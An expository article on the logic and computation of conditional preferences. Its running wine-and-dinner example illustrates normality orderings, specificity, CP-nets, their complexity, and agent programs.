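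A conditional about the best cases can coexist with another that seems to contradict it. "The best dinners have white wine" and "the best meat dinners have red wine" are both true of Diner A. Material conditionals can't coexist in this way, because whatever is true of all dinners is true of all meat dinners.

According to the encyclopedia, the logics of preference that grew out of work on conditionals and obligations differed considerably from those of Halldén and von Wright, and logicians still only partly understand the general relationship between the two groups.

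### An exception that rules itself out

Suppose the steakhouse adds a fish dish, which few customers order. Either diner might now say, "I prefer red to white here, but white with fish." People understand this easily, but a program that reads "red over white" as all-all, or as ceteris paribus with the main course fixed, will infer fish-red ≻ fish-white from the first half of the sentence and fish-white ≻ fish-red from the second. No ranking satisfies both, so the program must reject the sentence as contradictory.

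The "best outcomes" reading avoids the contradiction but has a strange consequence. Suppose the best dinners have red wine and the best fish dinners have white. If one of the best dinners had fish, it would also be one of the best fish dinners, so it would have white wine. But the best dinners have red, so none of them has fish. The program therefore infers that the diner would ideally avoid fish, although both diners like fish with white wine more than anything else on the menu.

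The philosopher John Horty raised this problem for logics of obligation with an example from etiquette. One ought not to eat with one's fingers, but one ought to do so when served asparagus. If "ought" describes the best outcomes, these two rules imply that one ought not to be served asparagus. Parent (2026) calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception" in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*. The ranking can mark a case as exceptional only by placing it lower, which also marks it as worse.

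### Ranking outcomes by how normal they are

In the steakhouse, "I prefer red to white" presumably means "as things normally go here". This is the *normality reading* of ceteris paribus. If the programmer can list the normal conditions, the basic language of preference is enough. Van Benthem and colleagues take the same example of red wine over white unless there is fish, and they add the normal condition to both sides:

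(¬fish ∧ red) ≻ (¬fish ∧ white)

For both diners, the formula reduces to meat-red ≻ meat-white, which is true. It implies nothing about fish dinners, so "white with fish" no longer contradicts it. The equality reading is more demanding. Van Benthem and colleagues observe that it roughly requires the preference to hold both under the normal condition and under its negation, and "red over white" fails under the negation.

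Usually nobody can list all the normal conditions. For example, the red wine should also be unspoiled, and the diner shouldn't be taking medicine that reacts with it. The standard solution is to give the program a second ordering of outcomes, from most to least normal, alongside the betterness ordering. In the steakhouse, the two meat dinners are more normal than the two fish dinners, whichever the diner prefers. "Normally, if A then B" means that B is true in all the most normal A-outcomes, so "normally, no fish" is true here. A preference under normal circumstances compares only the most normal outcomes on each side.

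The word "normally" can apply to a situation or to the result of an action. *Defeasible Modalities* (Britz and Varzinczak, 2013) illustrates the difference with a person who flips the light switch in a dark room and gets no light. The bulb may have already blown, so that the starting situation was abnormal, or the switch may have caused an overload, so that the situation was normal but the result was not. "In a normal room, flipping the switch always works" covers only rooms that are normal to begin with. "In any room, flipping the switch normally works" is about the most normal results of flipping the switch, even if the room itself is odd. Most earlier logics of "normally" could express only the first kind of statement, and the paper added operators for the second.

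The distinction affects what a program does in unusual places. Suppose a diner says, "Normally I want white wine with fish," and then visits a restaurant that serves every meal in complete darkness. If "normally" restricts the statement to normal restaurants, the program has no guidance. If it restricts the statement to the normal fish dinners available wherever the diner is, the program can still order white wine.

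### What a statement of desire assumes

Boutilier's 1994 work on qualitative decision theory uses both orderings to choose goals without numerical probabilities or utilities. The program infers what is normally the case from the known facts, then looks for the best outcomes in which those things are true. In the steakhouse, it would assume a meat dinner and choose red wine as the goal. If the diner then ordered fish, it would drop that assumption and choose white wine instead.

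Boutilier also separates features that the agent can influence from those it can't. Without this distinction, a program might adopt good weather as a goal. It might also treat a meat dinner as settled because most people order meat, even though the diner could still choose fish.

Lang, van der Torre and Weydert (2003), in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires*, keep the two orderings but define desire differently. In their logic, "given A, I desire B" means that the best of the most normal outcomes with A and B are better than the best of the most normal outcomes with A but not B. The most normal outcomes are picked separately for each side, so people can desire things that rarely happen. In the steakhouse, the most normal fish dinners are fish-white and fish-red, and Diner A prefers fish-white. The most normal meat dinners are meat-red and meat-white, and Diner A prefers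 meat-red. Diner A also prefers fish-white to meat-red, and so desires fish. A program that compared only the most normal dinners overall would miss this desire, because none of them includes fish.

The "hidden uncertainty" of the title is the unstated belief that such a statement depends on. A diner who says "I'd like the oysters" is comparing fresh oysters with the alternatives, because oysters in a decent restaurant are normally fresh. The diner doesn't mention freshness, and the sentence seems to be purely about taste. If the waiter admits that the oysters are four days old, the diner no longer wants them, even though the diner's ranking of complete outcomes hasn't changed.

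A program that stores only the preference "oysters over steak" can't distinguish a change of belief from a change of taste. It also can't distinguish between two people who refuse oysters, one because of the flavour and the other because of a bad experience at the restaurant. Only the second would change their mind after hearing that the restaurant has a new supplier.

These definitions ignore exceptional outcomes completely, however bad they are. If oysters are normally fine, the small chance of a week's illness doesn't count against them, as it would in an expected utility calculation. This hardly matters when choosing a wine, but the definitions would be a poor way to decide whether to buy fire insurance, since houses normally don't burn down.

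### Letting the more specific statement win

People often state an exception without saying what is normal. For example, someone might say they prefer white wine to red but prefer Amarone, a red, to white. These statements conflict, and the program has no ordering of normality to resolve the conflict. The usual rule is *specificity*, which means the statement about the narrower class takes precedence. It comes from research on reasoning with exceptions, where "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly".

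Ciaccia, Martinenghi and Torlone (2025), in *Preference Queries over Taxonomic Domains*, apply the rule to database searches. They note that people state preferences in general terms, while data are specific. For example, a customer prefers pasta to beef, but the menu lists lasagne and hamburger. They therefore give the program a *taxonomy*, which records that lasagne is a kind of pasta and hamburger a kind of beef. The customer's preference then ranks every pasta dish, including lasagne, at least as high as every beef dish, including hamburger.

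The main example is a shop with six bottles: two of Arneis (a white), two of Amarone (a red), one of Barolo (also a red) and one of Canaiolo. "White over red" ranks both bottles of Arneis above the Barolo and both Amarones, which gives six comparisons. "Amarone over white" ranks both Amarones above both bottles of Arneis, which adds four comparisons that reverse four of the first six. If the program keeps all ten, Amarone and Arneis tie. Five of the six bottles then count as best, since only the Barolo is strictly worse than another bottle.

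The program resolves the conflict in two steps:

1. It checks whether one statement is more specific. Whenever "Amarone over white" ranks one bottle above another, "white over red" ranks the same two bottles the other way round. The reverse isn't true, because "white over red" also covers the Barolo. So the Amarone statement is more specific.
2. It rewrites the general statement to leave out the disputed pairs. "White over red" becomes "white over any red except Amarone".

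The shortlist shrinks to three bottles: the two Amarones and the Canaiolo, which neither statement ranks.

A program also needs transitivity, for instance to infer that Amarone is better than Barolo. Unfortunately, the two requirements can work against each other. An example with dates, adapted from one in the paper, shows why. Suppose a traveller considers any autumn date at least as good as any September date, but prefers 10 September to 10 October. The general statement ranks 10 October above 10 September, so the program removes that one comparison. But 30 September is both an autumn date and a September date, so two other comparisons remain:

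- 10 October is at least as good as 30 September.
- 30 September is at least as good as 10 September.

By transitivity, 10 October is at least as good as 10 September, which restores the deleted comparison. The program can either delete it again and lose transitivity, or keep it and treat the two dates as equally good.

Ciaccia and colleagues prove that no procedure can always guarantee both properties. They treat transitivity as essential, because without it the "best" list may be empty or may change when someone adds an irrelevant item. Given transitivity, only two sequences of operations keep the remaining conflicts to a minimum. One adds the comparisons that follow by transitivity, applies specificity, and then adds the transitive comparisons again. The other applies specificity first and then follows the same three steps. In the worst case, one sequence returns a handful of items and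 the other returns a fixed share of the database. In the tests, the two sequences usually gave similar results, and the longer one tended to give slightly shorter lists.

In one test, 107 people searched a database of 232,470 used cars. They made an average of 3.4 statements per search, and conflicts occurred in 78 percent of cases. Participants had been told that conflicting preferences were allowed, so people may produce fewer conflicts without prompting. Even so, a program that rejected every apparent contradiction would have failed most of these users. In tests on artificial data, transitivity alone left about half of the relevant items on the shortlist. Adding specificity cut this to under 2 percent in the median run, but the average was as high as 20 percent because some randomly generated preferences referred to values that weren't in the data.

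The method inherits the forced ties of the all-all lift. If a customer prefers white wine to red and wines from Siena to wines from Asti, a white from Asti ties with a red from Siena, just as the jobs tied earlier. Specificity can't break the tie, because neither statement is narrower than the other. The customer can avoid the tie by adding conditions, such as "among wines from the same region", but has to know to add them.

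### Two orderings for rules with exceptions

Parent's paper combines specificity with a normality ordering. It deals with obligations rather than tastes, but the method works in the same way for a diner's wishes. Horty's etiquette example sets the standard, with a third rule that one ought to put one's napkin on one's lap. A good system should draw these conclusions:

- Given only "no fingers", it should infer "no fingers when eating asparagus", since nothing suggests an exception.
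- After learning the asparagus rule, it should withdraw that inference.
- It should still infer "napkin on lap when eating asparagus", because the exception concerns fingers and not napkins.
- It should still accept "no fingers" as a general rule, and it shouldn't infer "no asparagus".

Logicians call a system *nonmonotonic* if new information can cancel its earlier conclusions. A logic without exceptions does not allow this.

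Parent ranks outcomes twice, by different methods. For betterness, one outcome is at least as good as another if every rule it breaks is also broken by the other. A general rule doesn't count as broken where a more specific rule overrides it, so a person who eats asparagus with their fingers has broken nothing. One rule overrides another if it meets three conditions:

1. The two rules demand incompatible things.
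2. Its condition is strictly narrower.
3. Its condition is compatible with obeying the general rule.

The last condition excludes duties that arise only after a breach. "If you kill, kill gently" doesn't override "do not kill", because it applies only when someone breaks the general rule.

When outcomes are ranked by normality, an outcome that falls under an exception still violates the general expectation. Suppose people normally don't eat asparagus, but normally do in restaurants. The most normal outcome is to be outside a restaurant and not eating asparagus. Eating asparagus is less normal in either place, and being in a restaurant and not eating it is the least normal. The ordering counts violations of the most specific expectations first and uses the general ones only to break ties. This is sensible for expectations, since a flying penguin is stranger than a flightless one, even though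 flying makes it more like other birds.

A rule "if A, then B" holds when at least one of the most normal outcomes with both A and B is not equalled or beaten by any of the most normal outcomes with A but not B. The most normal outcomes are chosen separately within each group, as in the definition by Lang and colleagues.

In the steakhouse, the diner's wishes are "red wine" and "white if fish", and the expectation is "normally, no fish".

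| Dinner | How normal | Wishes broken |
|---|---|---|
| Meat-red | normal | none |
| Meat-white | normal | "red wine" |
| Fish-white | exceptional | none, because "white if fish" overrides "red wine" |
| Fish-red | exceptional | "white if fish" |

To test "red wine", the program compares the most normal red-wine dinner, meat-red, with the most normal white-wine dinner, meat-white. Only meat-white breaks a wish, so "red wine" holds. "White if fish" holds because fish-white is better than fish-red. "No fish" doesn't hold, because fish-white no longer breaks a wish and is therefore as good as the best meat dinner.

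Without the normality ordering, the test for "red wine" would include fish-white, which is as good as meat-red, and the general wish would no longer hold. Parent calls this the *drowning effect* and reports that an earlier system avoided the prohibited exception only by losing the general wish in this way. The effect matters for any program that checks whether people have followed the rules, because the program can't find violations of a rule that no longer holds.

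However, the protection works only if someone specifies that the exception is abnormal. If fish is as normal as meat, the program no longer treats "red wine" as a general wish. That is right for the two diners in an ordinary restaurant, who want red with one main course and white with the other. It would be wrong in a steakhouse, and the program cannot determine the kind of restaurant from the two wishes alone.

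### Where specificity gives no answer

Suppose a diner wants white wine with fish and red wine on birthdays, and orders fish on a birthday. Neither condition is narrower than the other, since each can hold without the other. Parent's system derives both that the wine should be white and that it should be red. It doesn't go on to derive every other possible preference, as some logics do after a contradiction. But it doesn't settle which wine to serve, and Parent leaves ranking the rules by strength to future work.

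Conditions can also cross in a taxonomy. If a customer prefers hamburger to any pasta and lasagne to any beef, the two statements conflict over hamburger and lasagne. The first is more specific about the beef and the second about the pasta, so neither overrides the other and the conflict remains. The rule also cannot resolve opposite statements of the same scope, such as "white over red" and "red over white", as Ciaccia and colleagues acknowledge.

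Sometimes one rule should override another, but the program can't detect this. Sole is a kind of fish, so "red with sole" should override "white with fish". But in Parent's definition, one condition is narrower than another only if this follows from propositional logic alone, which treats "sole" and "fish" as unrelated symbols. Adding a statement that all sole is fish doesn't help, because the definition uses background facts to detect conflicts between rules but not to compare their conditions. The programmer has to write the exception as "red with fish that is sole". A taxonomy that includes sole would supply the connection automatically.

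Specificity is most dangerous when it gives a clear but wrong answer. Suppose a diner has told the program "no nuts" because of an allergy, and later adds "pesto on Fridays". The restaurant makes its pesto with nuts, so the two wishes conflict on Fridays. The pesto wish has the narrower condition, and avoiding nuts is compatible with its being Friday, so by Parent's definition the pesto wish overrides "no nuts". The definition also suspends the general rule whenever the narrower condition is true, so a nut cake for dessert on a Friday wouldn't count as breaking it either. Specificity measures how many cases a statement covers, which has no fixed connection to how much the statement matters to the person who made it.

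## Writing many conditional preferences compactly and computing with them

Specificity is needed only when the conditions of several statements overlap. A conditional preference network, or *CP-net*, avoids this overlap by giving each feature one table, with a row for each setting of the features it depends on. Exactly one row of each table applies to any dinner. A diner who wants red wine except with fish fills in one row for meat and one for fish, so there is no general rule to override.

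The network is a graph with a node for each feature. An arrow runs from one feature, the *parent*, to another if the preference about the second depends on the value of the first. Each table row ranks the values of one feature for one setting of its parents. This ranking holds ceteris paribus, so it compares only outcomes that agree on every other feature.

### Diner A's network

For Diner A, the main course has no parents, and the wine has the main course as its only parent.

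| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | fish ≻ meat |
| Wine | fish | white ≻ red |
| Wine | meat | red ≻ white |

An *improving flip* changes one feature to a value that its table ranks higher and leaves the other features alone. Diner A's tables allow four:

- meat-white to meat-red, by the wine row for meat
- meat-red to fish-red, by the main-course row
- fish-red to fish-white, by the wine row for fish
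- meat-white to fish-white, by the main-course row

One outcome *dominates* another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. The first three flips form a chain through all four dinners, so the tables yield A's full ranking: fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white.

The preference for fish-red over meat-red comes from the main-course row, which applies whichever wine is served, and not from the wine table. Fish-red has the wrong wine for the food, while meat-red has the less preferred main course, and the second fault is worse. Boutilier and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because nobody has said that the main course matters more than the wine. In any such network, a fault in a parent outweighs a fault in one of its children. A programmer who draws an arrow from one variable to another therefore also makes the first more important, perhaps without noticing.

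### Adding more features

Suppose Diner A also prefers fruit to cake for dessert, whatever the rest of the meal. Adding this preference takes one more row and no arrows. There are now eight dinners, and flips settle 22 of the 28 pairs. The other six pairs are incomparable because one dinner has the better combination of food and wine and the other has the better dessert, as with fish-white with cake and fish-red with fruit. Fourteen completions of the eight dinners agree with the tables.

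If one feature depended on another, fewer pairs would be left unranked. Boutilier and colleagues describe a dinner in which the soup depends on the main course and the wine depends on the soup. Five rows of preferences then rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The remaining pair is a dinner with only the main course wrong and a dinner with both the soup and the wine wrong. The network ranks one fault in a parent as worse than one fault further down, but it doesn't determine whether one fault in a parent is worse than two further down.

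The savings grow quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes/no features produce 1,048,576 outcomes, but if each feature has at most two parents, it needs at most four rows, or at most 80 in all. Those rows imply 10,485,760 direct comparisons before the program applies transitivity.

The limit on parents is essential, however, because each extra yes/no parent doubles the size of a table. A feature that depended on all 19 others would need 524,288 rows. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) write the conditions as logical formulas, so that "white if there is fish or a cream sauce" can replace several rows. This can make a table exponentially shorter, but it makes it harder to check that the conditions cover every case without contradicting each other. They prove that this check is coNP-complete, which makes it as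 hard as checking that a propositional formula is always true.

### When each feature depends on the other

Diner B wants fish with white wine and meat with red wine, whether the waiter asks about the dish or the wine first. Each feature is therefore a parent of the other.

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | white | fish ≻ meat |
| Main course | red | meat ≻ fish |
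| Wine | fish | white ≻ red |
| Wine | meat | red ≻ white |

These rows allow flips from fish-red and from meat-white to both well-matched dinners, fish-white and meat-red, and no flip leads away from either. The network is consistent, since no dinner dominates itself, but it omits part of B's ranking. B prefers fish-white to meat-red and fish-red to meat-white, but the dinners in each pair differ in two features, and no chain of flips connects them.

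Goldsmith and colleagues use the same kind of diner to argue for allowing cycles in networks, because no acyclic network produces these preferences. For this menu, there are 16 ways to fill in the four rows, and they fall into four groups.

| Dependence | Ways to fill in the rows | Undecided pairs | Rankings that fit, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature depends on the other, as for A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
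| Neither depends on the other | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Each depends on the other, consistently, as for B | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Each depends on the other, inconsistently | 2 | none can be ranked | 0 |

Every ranking fits some network, but only eight rankings can be recovered in full from their networks. If the program allows only acyclic networks, a third of the rankings don't fit any network. The excluded share grows with the number of features. Goldsmith and colleagues cite a result that acyclic networks over yes/no features fit exponentially fewer rankings than there are.

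The inconsistent networks describe a diner who prefers red wine with fish and white with meat, but also prefers meat with red wine and fish with white. Each preference is possible by itself, but together they form a cycle in which fish with red wine is preferred to fish with white, meat with red to fish with red, meat with white to meat with red, and fish with white to meat with white.

An acyclic network never has this problem. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by constructing a ranking that satisfies every row. They take a feature with no parents and put all outcomes with its best value first, then those with its second-best value, and so on. Within each group, they repeat the procedure with the remaining features.

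They also doubt that people need cycles very often. A cycle implies that its features are equally important, and they found it hard to invent natural examples. Their own work on web pages supplied one, since the best way to show one part of a page can depend on how its neighbours appear, and vice versa. Matching wine to food, or a shirt to a jacket, seems an equally ordinary example. For B, the programmer can merge the two features into a single "dinner" feature with four values and rank all four in one row, which restores B's full ranking. But merging ten yes/no features would require someone to rank 1,024 values.

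Indifference can also cause trouble. Suppose a diner says, "I don't mind whether I have fish or meat, as long as the wine goes with it." The obvious network has fish ∼ meat in the first table and A's two rows in the wine table. It implies:

fish-white ≻ fish-red ∼ meat-red ≻ meat-white ∼ fish-white

So fish-white is better than itself, although the diner said nothing odd. The error is in the first row, which means that the diner is indifferent between fish and meat *with the same wine*. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this with the rule that if two values of a feature are equally good, the tables of its children should have the same rankings for both. This diner's preferences break the rule, so they need B's network or a merged feature.

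### Finding the best outcome

In an acyclic network, the program can find the best outcome by visiting each feature after its parents and choosing the value that the relevant row ranks highest. For Diner A, it chooses fish, then white wine. It visits each feature once, so its running time is proportional to the number of features.

The same method works when some values are fixed. If the restaurant has only red wine, the program keeps red and chooses fish. This is the best available dinner because the program could reach it from any other available dinner by changing features in the same order, each time for the better.

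Boutilier and colleagues describe medical software that uses this method to lay out a patient's record. A doctor has stated preferences about how to show six items, including a CT scan, an X-ray and written notes. At first the program hides the CT scan and shows the X-ray divided into regions. If a reader zooms in on one corner of the CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and uses the same preferences to choose again how to show the other items. It then shows the plain X-ray and a summary of the notes.

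The method can fail if the restriction applies to a combination of features. Suppose the kitchen won't serve white wine with fish. The program chooses fish, then can't choose white, so it switches to red. In this example, that gives A's best remaining dinner, but with more features, an early choice may rule out something important later. The program then has to search the permitted outcomes and compare them with one another.

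### Comparing two outcomes

To check whether one outcome dominates another, the program starts from the supposedly worse one and looks for a chain of flips to the better one. In an acyclic network, such a chain exists exactly when the preference holds in every completion. The chain can be hard to find, because a flip that improves the dinner may not lead toward the target outcome.

Suppose the program has to determine whether fish-red dominates meat-white for Diner A. If it changes meat to fish first, it arrives at fish-white. That is A's best dinner, so no further flip is possible and the program can't reach fish-red. If it changes the wine first, it goes from meat-white to meat-red and then to fish-red.

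Boutilier and colleagues avoid such dead ends in tree-shaped networks of yes/no features, where no feature has more than one parent. Their algorithm works from the bottom of the tree:

1. Start from the supposedly worse outcome.
2. Set aside any feature that already has its target value and has no children still in play.
3. Among the remaining features, find one that can improve while none of its descendants can, and flip it.
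4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Answer "yes" when no features remain, and "no" if some remain but none meets the condition in step 3.

In the example, step 3 selects the wine before the main course, so the program finds the chain without backtracking. The program's running time grows with the square of the number of features, and some comparisons need a chain whose length grows at the same rate.

This rule isn't enough if a feature has two parents. In another of their examples, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose the program starts with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. The shirt can't improve yet, but the jacket and the trousers both can. If the program changes the jacket, the white shirt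 becomes preferable, and changing the shirt reaches the target. If it changes the trousers first, it can't change them back, because white trousers are never an improvement, so it has to return to the start and try the jacket.

Often a program only has to produce a sensible list, such as a page of products with the most suitable near the top. It can then use an easier test, which checks whether one outcome may be listed above another without contradicting the tables. The test compares the two outcomes on each feature that differs between them but whose ancestors all have the same values in both. If the first outcome has the better value on one of these features, the second doesn't dominate it, so the first may be listed above it. For example, fish-red with cake has the better main course and meat-red with fruit has the better dessert, so neither dominates the other and either may come first.

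This test is quick, and it always permits at least one of the two orders. A program can use it to sort any set of outcomes so that no outcome dominates one listed above it. But the list also puts incomparable outcomes in some order, and a customer may take that order as a recommendation.

### How hard the questions are

The cost of an answer depends mostly on the shape of the network. In the table, n is the number of features.

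| Question | Network | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is the best outcome, given some fixed values? | acyclic | proportional to n |
| Is there an outcome that nothing dominates? | general | NP-complete |
| Which of two outcomes may come first in a list? | acyclic | proportional to n |
| Does one outcome dominate another? | tree, yes/no features | proportional to n² |
| Does one outcome dominate another? | no loops even if one ignores the arrows' directions, yes/no features, limited parents | polynomial |
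| Does one outcome dominate another? | at most one directed path between any two features, yes/no features | NP-complete |
| Does one outcome dominate another? | general, even if consistent | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the network consistent? | acyclic | no test needed |
| Is the network consistent? | general | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial-time algorithms can still be slow. With two parents per feature, the bound for loop-free networks grows as n⁷. Boutilier and colleagues left open the exact difficulty of dominance in acyclic networks with many paths between features. The problem is at least NP-hard, and the shortest chain can be exponentially long if the number of parents is unlimited.

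PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with modest memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. Its hardest problems, called PSPACE-complete, are probably harder than NP-complete ones. Dominance is in PSPACE because a program that guesses one flip at a time needs to store only the current outcome and the target.

The proof that it is among the hardest uses planning. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, each with conditions under which it works. A table row resembles an action, such as "if the main course is meat, change the wine from white to red", and a chain of flips is then a plan. Boutilier and colleagues used this resemblance to treat dominance as planning. Goldsmith and colleagues did the reverse and turned any planning problem of a standard kind into a question about dominance, in three steps:

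1. They add a counter that goes up by one with every action and never goes down. No plan can then return to an earlier state, so the resulting network is consistent.
2. They split each action into steps that change one feature at a time, because a flip can't change two. An extra feature marks which action is in progress.
3. They give each feature a copy. The original always "wants" to match its copy, and the copy moves when the plan allows it. This fills in the missing table rows without creating new routes.

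Since planning is PSPACE-complete, testing dominance must be too, and a similar argument applies to checking consistency. Goldsmith and colleagues also show that proving two outcomes incomparable is no easier, so a program can't avoid the difficulty by trying to prove that neither outcome dominates the other.

A less demanding check may be enough for a shop. Domshlak, Rossi and colleagues ask only whether some outcome exists that nothing dominates (*Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences*, 2009). If so, the shop can recommend it, even if there are cycles among worse options. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with fish, but red if the fish comes with a spicy sauce. If the programmer enters both statements as they stand, the statements contradict each other for spicy fish. The shop can still recommend fish with white wine and no sauce, provided the diner doesn't prefer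 to have the sauce.

This check is NP-complete in general. The proof translates each clause "x or y or z" of a logical formula into the preference "if neither x nor y, then z rather than not z". Making z true improves any outcome that violates the clause, so the undominated outcomes are exactly those that satisfy the formula. The check takes polynomial time if the statements' dependencies are acyclic and each feature has few parents.

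These older results remain the standard references. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's July 2025 entry on preference logic still cites papers from 2004 and 2008 for algorithms that find the best outcome. The practical lesson for designers is to keep the network acyclic where the person's preferences permit it, and to avoid dominance queries when a best outcome or a plausible list is enough.

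### What the tables leave out

Diner A might add that the wine matters more than the dessert. A CP-net cannot express this, because each row compares dinners that differ in one feature, and the remark is about dinners that differ in two, such as fish-white with cake and fish-red with fruit. *TCP-nets* (the T stands for "trade-offs") extend CP-nets with arrows for relative importance. An arrow from wine to dessert means that, with the main course fixed, a better wine outweighs any change of dessert. The relative importance of two features may also depend on a third.

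Nic Wilson, a co-author of the complexity paper by Goldsmith and colleagues, took another route. In Wilson's *CP-theories*, which Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022), in *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, summarise, a statement can release some features from "other things being equal". Its form is

u : x ≻ x′ [W]

Given u, the person prefers x to x′ regardless of the values of the features in W, as long as all other features stay the same. If W is empty, this statement is an ordinary CP-net row. If W contains every other feature and there is no condition, the statement is the all-all lift.

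If A's two wine preferences hold regardless of dessert, they settle five of the six pairs that the dessert left open. Only fish-red with cake and meat-red with fruit remain incomparable. If the preference for fish also holds regardless of dessert, the fish dinner ranks above the meat dinner, and all eight dinners are ranked.

Two such statements can contradict each other, as the strict all-all preferences about pay and hours did. They also don't let Diner B express fish-white ≻ meat-red. B would have to prefer fish regardless of wine or white regardless of main course. The first would imply fish-red ≻ meat-red and the second meat-white ≻ meat-red, and B has neither preference.

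Features with many values, such as price, can also make preference tables long. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* describes an online trader who wants a high price when selling and a low one when buying, accepts cheques up to $50, and wants a credit card above that. An ordinary table for the payment method would need a row for every price from $1 to $1,000. A more-or-less network needs two rows, one for prices up to $50 and one for prices above $50.

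The saving requires every row for the price to rank the values in the same order or in exactly the reverse order, and a single threshold to capture the price's effect on other features. The trader couldn't use this method to ask for cheques up to $50, cards up to $500 and bank transfers above that, which needs two thresholds. When both conditions hold, the program needs to try only two representative prices, one on each side of the threshold, while searching for a chain. Comparing outcomes is then no harder, in terms of complexity class, than with yes/no features in a network of the same shape.

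Despite their name, more-or-less networks don't represent how much someone prefers one thing to another. When selling, the trader prefers both $900 and $101 to $100, and the network represents these two preferences in the same way.

### Turning the tables into penalties

Because dominance is slow to test, a program may be better off with numbers that approximate the network. Domshlak and colleagues give each outcome a penalty, with lower penalties for better outcomes. They do this with *soft constraints*, which assign a cost to an unwanted choice instead of forbidding it. The method requires an acyclic network and works upwards from the features without children:

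1. Give each feature without children a weight of 1.
2. For every other feature, multiply each child's weight by the number of values that child can take, and add the results.
3. For each feature of an outcome, multiply the weight by the number of places its value stands below the best one in the relevant row. Add these to get the penalty.

In Diner A's network, wine and dessert have no children, so each has a weight of 1. The main course's only child is wine, so its weight is 1 × 2 = 2. The dessert adds 1 if it is cake.

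| Dinner | With fruit | With cake |
|---|---|---|
| Fish-white | 0 | 1 |
| Fish-red | 1 | 2 |
| Meat-red | 2 | 3 |
| Meat-white | 3 | 4 |

All 22 comparisons that A's tables settle come out correctly. This holds beyond the example because a parent's weight is always greater than the largest penalty its children could add when the parent improves, so every improving flip lowers the total. The program can compute the weights quickly if features have few parents, and comparing two outcomes takes one pass through the features.

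The drawback is that the six incomparable pairs become comparable. Three become ties, including fish-white with cake and fish-red with fruit. In the other three, one meal has a lower penalty and ranks higher. For instance, fish-white with cake has a penalty of 1 and beats meat-red with fruit, which has a penalty of 2, although Diner A has never said whether a better main course makes up for a worse dessert. The difference of 1 also doesn't measure how much A would mind getting the lower-ranked meal. The weights come from the shape of the graph, so adding a child of the wine would raise the weights of both the wine and the main course, even if A's feelings about them stayed the same.

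Domshlak and colleagues compare this with an alternative that gives each outcome a list of scores, one per feature, and ranks outcomes by the first position where their lists differ. They present the alternative as a strict ranking of all outcomes, but prefer the penalties as a "less brutal" approximation because a tie at least leaves the choice to the user. As printed, however, their rule for combining scores keeps only the first fault. Meat-red and meat-white would both count as "wrong main course" and tie, although A's tables rank them. Combining the lists position by position would fix this.

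A tie between incomparable dinners can also lead the program to infer preferences that A never expressed, as in the earlier example of the improved fish. Numbers are still attractive when a shop has to combine a customer's wishes with its own restrictions, such as delivery times or parts that don't fit together, because existing constraint solvers can handle both at once. The shop should keep the original tables too, so that it can tell which comparisons came from the customer.

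### Preferences inside an agent program

Mohajeriparizi and colleagues use conditional preferences to fill in vague instructions given to *BDI agents*, which are programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a program usually has several plans for reaching a goal, but the goal itself may be incomplete. For example, "Go and order a meal" leaves open the restaurant, soup, main course and wine. By default, these programs take the first option that fits, so the result depends on the order in which the options are written.

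Their solution is to write preferences as rules in the style of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one rule, the agent prefers fish to meat, when the soup and wine are the same, if it believes it is in a French restaurant. Under another, it prefers meat to fish in an Italian one. Further rules match the soup to the main course and the wine to the soup. In the French restaurant, the agent orders vegetable soup, fish and red wine.

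The rules are active only while their conditions match the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is at home and receives an instruction to order a meal with meat. It follows a rule that favours Italian restaurants for meat and goes to the Italian one. Once it arrives, its belief about its location changes, other rules become active, and it chooses fish soup and white wine. In a CP-net, the restaurant would depend on the main course and the main course on the restaurant, which is a cycle. The agent avoids this cycle by choosing the restaurant first and consulting the other rules only after it arrives.

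The rules can also express preferences that CP-nets and CP-theories cannot. A programmer can rank red wine above "any other drink" without knowing which drinks a restaurant will have. One rule can compare options that differ in two features, so each of B's missing preferences, fish-white ≻ meat-red and fish-red ≻ meat-white, needs only one rule. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues warn that rules of this kind can easily create cycles.

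To choose a dinner, the agent looks for one that no other available dinner beats. The published code tests each pair directly against the rules and doesn't follow chains. This works if every combination is on the menu, because the first flip in any chain of improvements already gives a better dinner, but it can fail on a shorter menu. Suppose only fish-red and meat-white are left for Diner A. Fish-red is better, but the chain that proves it runs through meat-red, which is no longer available. With A's three table rows as its only rules, the agent finds no rule that compares the two remaining dinners, so it counts both as best and takes whichever comes first. A programmer could let the agent follow chains through unavailable dinners, but each comparison would then require a dominance search, with the computational difficulty described above.

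## Handling conflicts, gaps and changes of preference

Suppose a program collects four statements from one diner over several months:

1. With fish, white wine rather than red.
2. With red wine, fish rather than meat.
3. With meat, red wine rather than white.
4. With white wine, meat rather than fish.

None of these is odd, and any three can be true together. But all four, taken in order, form a cycle:

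fish-white ≻ fish-red ≻ meat-red ≻ meat-white ≻ fish-white

By transitivity, fish-white is better than itself. The first three statements give Diner A's ranking, and the fourth closes the circle.

### Dropping or ranking the statements

The simplest repair is to drop a statement. Whichever one the program drops, the other three put all four dinners in order.

| Dropped statement | Remaining ranking, best to worst |
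|---|---|
| With fish, white over red | fish-red, meat-red, meat-white, fish-white |
| With red, fish over meat | meat-red, meat-white, fish-white, fish-red |
| With meat, red over white | meat-white, fish-white, fish-red, meat-red |
| With white, meat over fish | fish-white, fish-red, meat-red, meat-white |

Every dinner is best in one row and worst in another, so a program that drops a statement at random could recommend any of them. A more cautious program that accepted only the comparisons that hold in all four rows would accept none.

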